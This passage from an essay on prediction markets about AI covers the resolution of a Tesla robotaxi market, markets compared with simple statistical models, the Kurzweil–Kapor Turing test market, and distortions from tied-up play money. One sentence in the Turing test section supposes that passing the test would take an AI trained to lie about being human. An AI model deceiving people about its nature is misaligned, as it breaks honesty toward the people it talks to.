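| June 2026 | 14% | 245 | Listing of Reeves's markets |

Waiting was better than ruling in September, because nobody outside Tesla knew then what the monitors were doing. But the eight rules had become fourteen, and Reeves proposed further tests in the comments, including that the miles driven with an empty driver's seat should grow roughly exponentially in the first year and that the cars should be at least as safe as human drivers. Markos Giannopoulos, the most persistent defender of YES, thought safety was irrelevant, since plenty of human taxi drivers are worse than average.

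A commenter on the LessWrong post *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* warned that more detailed rules are more likely to depart from the question people care about. Reeves mostly avoided that. Whether the car needs a human watching it is central to level 4, and some of his clarifications made a YES resolution easier. For example, a button that asked the car to stop when it was safe wouldn't count against Tesla. The growth test is harder to defend, because a company can have a level 4 car and still expand slowly.

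### Reeves changes his mind about Tesla

In January 2026, Tesla began giving some rides with no employee in the car. Reeves admitted in AGI Friday that he had expected no launch the previous summer, and that "my credibility takes a hit there". He still thought it increasingly likely that the launch had been a controlled demonstration. He also wanted to amend his lidar prediction to say that Tesla needed either lidar or another year of AI progress. He later told readers to treat the amendment as an excuse and count him as wrong if Tesla succeeded soon.

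The following month, Reeves reviewed the federal crash data in *Tesla Robotaxis vs Human Drivers (and Waymos and Zooxes)*, a post in AGI Friday. Tesla had reported nine incidents in six months, but its mileage was unclear. Reeves estimated between about 136,000 and 456,000 miles, or one incident every 15,000 to 51,000 miles, and couldn't tell whether the cars were better or worse than human drivers. The low estimate assumed that Tesla's published total included California, where its cars had a human in the driver's seat. Giannopoulos argued on Manifold that the total covered only Austin. Reeves checked, agreed and corrected his newsletter. He had described himself as "NO-biased", and the correction helped the YES side, so this is good evidence for his claim that a market's creator can have a stake in it and still be fair.

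In May he changed his view of the cars themselves. Tesla had finally released details of its incidents, which now totaled 17 over roughly 2 million miles. Reeves explained in AGI Friday's *Teslapologetics* (2026) that he blamed the robotaxis for five or six of them. That is one every 330,000 to 400,000 miles, while he estimated that humans cause an accident every 100,000 to 500,000 miles. He had also suspected that remote staff were secretly supervising the cars, but Tesla had told Senator Edward Markey that nobody monitors them remotely in real time. Tesla said a remote operator can take over only once a car has stopped, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. One operator had driven a robotaxi over a curb and into a metal fence. Reeves had bought a Tesla by then, and he judged that recent models running the latest software were effectively between level 3 and level 4, with several caveats.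 These models had no lidar, so his prediction about sensors was looking wrong.

This evidence weakens two arguments for NO, but the market is about August 2025, and Tesla drove most of those miles later, while it was still improving the software. The summer's record is too short to help. Even at the highest of Reeves's accident rates for human drivers, a driver would have only about a 7% chance of causing an accident in 7,000 miles, so a clean first month would have proved very little. Musk said in November 2025 that Tesla had solved autonomy or was "within a few months" of solving it unsupervised. Reeves took this as an apparent admission that the cars hadn't been level 4 in August.

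Reeves had set June 22, 2026, a year after the launch, as the date for a default NO. He would presume that the cars hadn't been level 4 if safety monitors were still present, or if the monitors were gone but Tesla still hadn't been open about remote operation and how often humans had to intervene. As of April, he and Giannopoulos both accepted the June deadline, according to Manifold.

Tesla may have met the condition about monitors. The headline of BASENOR's *Tesla Austin Robotaxi Fleet Goes Fully Unsupervised at One Year* (2026) suggests so, although BASENOR sells Tesla accessories and isn't the strongest source. The letter to Markey answered much of the question about remote operation but didn't include the intervention data.

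Growth had also been slow. In July 2025, Musk predicted that the service would probably reach half the US population by the end of that year, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Are Nowhere Near Musk’s Outlandish Vision* (2026). Molla reported in *Elon Musk expects Tesla Robotaxis to be “widespread” in the US* that by mid-2026 Tesla was running some cars without monitors in three Texas cities. DSHR's Blog (2026) estimated that Tesla's cars drove 380,000 driverless miles in the first year, a distance Waymo covers in a day.

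Under Reeves's rules, the market should therefore resolve NO. That would make his main forecast correct, although he was wrong to expect no launch at all. The latest known price is 14%, from June 2026, when the market was still open. If Reeves kept to his default, he has since resolved it NO.

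## How much evidence about AI does a market price carry?

Clear rules and a fair judge let people check whether a forecast came true, but they don't make the forecast accurate. Reeves doesn't seem to have published a general argument for trusting market prices about AI. In the newsletter AGI Friday, he uses them partly to follow opinion. In August 2025, he cited the Tesla market's fall to 19% as a sign of growing skepticism. He also uses prices, including some from outside Manifold, to check his own predictions. When he predicted that Tesla would launch no true robotaxis that summer, he noted that stock market investors apparently still gave Musk a chance. Prices can be useful for both purposes without being very accurate.

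In April 2025, Manifold advertised that its forecasts were on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability. Nobody can observe the true probability of a single event, so a figure like this has to come from comparing prices with outcomes across many markets. Prices are well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the questions priced at 70% resolve YES. But only resolved questions can be counted, and Reeves's biggest open AI questions run to the end of 2027 or later. A site can also be well calibrated overall but wrong about AI, because a few bad AI prices would hardly affect the average.

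### Markets against simple statistics

Reeves's own research on prediction markets made him more skeptical of them than most of their fans are. In 2007, a *Wall Street Journal* article likened the markets to crystal balls, which annoyed Reeves and some colleagues enough that they measured how much better markets were than other methods. "Prediction Without Markets" (2010), by Reeves, Sharad Goel, Duncan Watts and David Pennock, compared markets with polls and simple models on American football games, baseball games and the box office revenue of Hollywood films. Markets predicted better, but Reeves calls the difference "razor thin" in AGI Friday.

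The comparison uses root mean squared error (RMSE). To calculate it, you square each forecast's error, average the squares and take the square root. If one forecast of a winning margin is off by 5 points and another by 15, the RMSE is √((25 + 225) ÷ 2), or 11.2 points. That is more than the plain average of 10 because squaring gives extra weight to large errors.

For football, the crudest model takes account only of which team is playing at home, and its RMSE is 14.5 points. Adding the teams' win-loss records reduces the error by 0.8 points. Using a prediction market instead reduces it by another 0.4, or about 3%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander's reply to Reeves. (Alexander calls these percentage points, but they must be points on the scoreboard. Someone who gave every team a 50% chance of winning would be off by 50 percentage points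 every time, not 14.5.)

For films, the crudest model predicts that every film will earn the average, $8.1 million. A better model uses the number of screens showing the film and the number of people searching for it online. The market's error was about 6% smaller than the better model's, measured on a logarithmic scale, where the step from $1 million to $10 million is as big as the step from $10 million to $100 million.

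Reeves's current explanation is that most events are about as hard to forecast as next month's weather. In a game between two top teams, a simple rule might give the higher seed a 60% chance, and he doubts even a very capable AI could do much better. So he expects AI to become only slightly better than people at forecasting, although he expects it to become far better at most other things.

Alexander replies that sports are unusually unpredictable by design. Leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, because nobody would watch if the winner were obvious. He also thinks the simple models already include most of the useful information. The number of screens showing a film already distinguishes a Disney blockbuster from an indie film, so a market can add only what the screen count misses. In football, the market's extra 0.4 points is half the gain from knowing how good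 the two teams are, which he considers a lot.

Reeves and his coauthors had anticipated the objection about evenly matched teams, and repeated the football analysis using only games between a team that had won at least 9 of its last 16 games and one that had lost at least 9. The RMSE was 13.0 points for the prediction market and 13.5 for the win-loss model, so the market's advantage was still small. Alexander wasn't convinced, because forecasters do much better on geopolitics. He compared Brier scores, which average the squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. Sports markets improve on that by about 0.04, and professional forecasters by 0.13 on geopolitical questions. Some of that difference comes from easy geopolitical questions, such as whether the US will bomb Canada next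 month.

Alexander thinks some AI questions could be more predictable still. Someone who really understood AI and economics might be able to predict whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050, whereas no amount of understanding would help them predict a coin toss. That seems right about some of the big questions, but today's prices can't reflect facts that no trader understands yet, even if the answer depends on them.

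The 2010 study doesn't show how well markets predict AI milestones. Forecasters can fit a football model to thousands of earlier games, but a milestone such as the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis can happen only once, so traders get little practice at this kind of question. AI forecasters also have no obvious equivalent of a win-loss record, so the study doesn't show that a simple formula would do as well as Reeves's traders. The study's practice of comparing a price with the best simple alternative does carry over to AI, where that alternative is usually to extend a trend line.

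Extrapolating from trends worked well in one recent case. People who did this had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027, Alexander recalls in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. But forecasters on Metaculus, a site where people submit probabilities instead of betting, gave only a 15% chance that a bot would win that summer's Metaculus Cup. AI systems then took the top two places, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). Events with a 15% chance happen about one time in seven, so this isn't strong evidence against the forecasters. Alexander also says that AI experts have beaten professional forecasters at predicting the course of AI, which suggests that general forecasting skill isn't enough.

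### The Turing test by the end of 2029

Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* that many important questions are long-term, conditional or hard to resolve. Reeves's math market is conditional, and his Tesla market was hard to resolve. His largest open AI market, on the Turing test from the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, is long-term.

The rules, which Manifold reproduces, require three human judges and three human "foils" whom the judges don't know. Each judge chats by text for two hours with each of the four candidates (the computer and the three foils), for a total of 24 hours of interviews per trial. Each session has at least three trials. The judges then vote on which candidates are human. The Long Now Foundation, which runs the site where the bet was made, announces the winner.

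Reeves's market was at 58% in early April 2025 and 52% that autumn, according to Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*. Its latest known price was 54% in June 2026, according to Accrue's listing of his markets, *Manifold Creator*. Two other Manifold markets on the same bet had similar prices, 60% in July 2025 and 55% in the autumn. Forecasters on Metaculus were much more confident. In late October 2025, the 525 forecasters on Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) put the chance at 85%.

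Part of the gap may come from doubts about whether anyone will build an AI to take the test. In spring 2025, traders discussed an experiment in which people who chatted with GPT-4.5 and a human picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. But the chats lasted only five minutes, and one trader who had tried the test online thought the participants weren't very sharp. Passing the two-hour version would probably take an AI trained to lie about being human, which companies train their models not to do. One trader commented on Manifold that they had sold YES shares in a related market for this reason. Another replied to similar doubts that Long Bets seemed committed to holding a test in 2029, and that Kurzweil or Kapor might concede without one.

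Suppose there is an 85% chance that someone could build an AI able to pass by 2029, and a 60% chance that, if so, someone builds it and the test goes ahead. The chance of a YES is then 51%, close to Reeves's market price. This would also explain why the price hardly moved between April 2025 and June 2026, even though AI improved a great deal. But the Metaculus question has the same rules, so this can explain the gap between the two forecasts only if Metaculus forecasters worry less that nobody will build the AI or that the test won't happen.

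The result in 2029 won't do much to show which site was right. A YES is only 1.6 times as likely if the true chance was 85% as if it was 52%. A NO would be stronger evidence for Manifold, because it is 3.2 times as likely at 52% as at 85%.

### Mana tied up for four years

Betting on 2029 also ties up mana that a trader could use elsewhere. Suppose a trader in late 2025 agrees with Metaculus that the chance is 85%, but could earn 15% a year by betting on short-term questions. Over four years, Ṁ1 would grow to 1.15⁴, or Ṁ1.75. The trader expects a YES share to be worth Ṁ0.85 on average in 2029, so today it is worth 0.85 ÷ 1.75, or Ṁ0.49, to them. A NO share is worth 0.15 ÷ 1.75, or Ṁ0.09. The trader should buy YES only below 49% and NO only when YES is above 91%. At any price in between, they don't bet, so their opinion doesn't affect the price.

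If every trader could earn 15% a year elsewhere, a price of 52% would carry very little information. Only people who thought the chance was above 91% would find YES worth buying, and only people who thought it was below 16% would find NO worth buying. Everyone else would stay out. At 5% a year, only people whose estimates fell between about 42% and 63% would stay out.

Other prices suggest that traders don't usually demand a return of 15% a year. In June 2026, Reeves's market on level 5 self-driving cars before 2030 was at 78%. Even someone certain of a YES would expect to make only about 7% a year by buying at that price and waiting. If traders accept 7%, one who believes in an 85% chance of passing the Turing test should have bought YES at any price up to about 65%. Traders can also sell early if the price moves their way. Tied-up mana therefore probably explains only part of the gap with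 Metaculus.

Loans reduce what traders give up by waiting for a market to resolve. Manifold has at times lent traders back part of their stake, which lets them bet the same mana twice. With an interest-free loan of half the stake, the trader who wants 15% a year would buy YES up to 62%, instead of 49%, and NO once YES rose above 89%. With an interest-free loan of the whole stake, the trader would give up nothing by waiting.

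In 2025, some Manifold users built structured loans after one of them noticed how hard it is for prices to get close to 100%. Discounted at 15% a year, a share that is certain to pay Ṁ1 in twelve months is worth only Ṁ0.87 now, so buying it at Ṁ0.95 is worthwhile only for a trader who can borrow at a low rate. The Forecasting newsletter (2025) compared what followed to a play-money version of the 2008 financial crash.

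Markets on AGI have a further problem, because a correct bet might pay off in a world where nobody cares about the winnings. A commenter on the newsletter Hyperdimensional found it hard to see what money or reputation anyone would gain after AGI by having predicted it. Suppose a trader thinks AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by some date, but would value mana only half as much afterward. A YES share then breaks even at

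price = (0.6 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4) = 43%.

If all traders felt this way, the price would be 17 points below the probability they believed. The effect should be smaller for the Turing test, since an AI could pass it without changing the world much. It should also be smaller for people who bet mainly for fun, as many do with play money.

### When few people trade

The 985 traders in the Turing-test market bet on a single yes-or-no question, but the 72 in the market on the year of AGI had to spread their bets over many possible years. Total trading in the AGI market grew by only about Ṁ3,800 between October 2025 and June 2026. The trader who thought superhuman math was absurdly unlikely bet about twice that much on NO in the math market. A trader with an equally strong opinion could have dominated the AGI market's prices.

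The prices for separate years can still be useful together. *Forecasting AGI*, a February 2025 comparison of forecasts on Manifold and Metaculus, used Manifold's prices to estimate the cumulative chance of AGI over time, which rose quickly at first and more slowly after 2029. This makes sense, because if AGI takes that long, it is probably harder than people expected, and governments will have had more time to slow it down.

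Having many traders doesn't guarantee a steady forecast either. "AGI When?", the market behind Manifold's large clock, has about 1,100 traders and Ṁ1.1 million of volume. It asks when an AI will be able to pass a high-quality Turing test, and its expected year has moved a lot:

| When | Expected year |
|---|---|
| About late 2024 | 2032 |
| Early April 2025 | 2031 |
| Later in spring 2025 | 2034 |
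| Probably between spring 2025 and early February 2026 | 2046 |
| After February 2, 2026 | 2036 and 2038 |

Some of this movement comes from the way Manifold calculates the expected year. It uses a mean weighted by each year's price, so distant years have a large effect. When the mean was 2031, a trader on Manifold added up the prices for 2025 through 2029 and got 62%. The median, the year by which the chance reaches 50%, was therefore 2029 or earlier. In October 2025, the median on Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was close to that, at May 10, 2029.

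The last year on the market, 2049, also covers every later year. Reeves had overlooked this problem when he bet heavily on "after 2025", and he worried that he would lose everything if the answer turned out to be 2051. Moving 10 percentage points from 2029 to 2049 raises the mean by two years. A change that small could explain the difference between the readings of 2036 and 2038, and no new comments appeared between them. An early trader complained that one person could swing the estimate if nobody was ready to push it back. At the time, Manifold's price for 2043 was three times its price for 2042 or 2044, for no apparent reason.

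The 2046 estimate is harder to justify, unless it was a display error. Since the range stops at 2049, a mean of 2046 allows at most a 15% chance of success by the end of 2029. Yet every known price in Reeves's market from April 2025 to June 2026 put the chance of an AI passing the Kurzweil–Kapor test above 50%. An AI that passed that test would also count in "AGI When?", so the two prices were inconsistent.

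A trader could have bought the years through 2029 in "AGI When?" for at most Ṁ0.15 and a NO share in Reeves's market for about Ṁ0.48. If an AI passed by the deadline, the first bet would pay Ṁ1, and otherwise the second would. The trader would turn Ṁ0.63 into Ṁ1 either way, as long as the markets' creators followed their rules. But over four years that return is only about 12% a year, so a trader who could earn 15% elsewhere would not have made these bets, even though the two prices contradicted each other.
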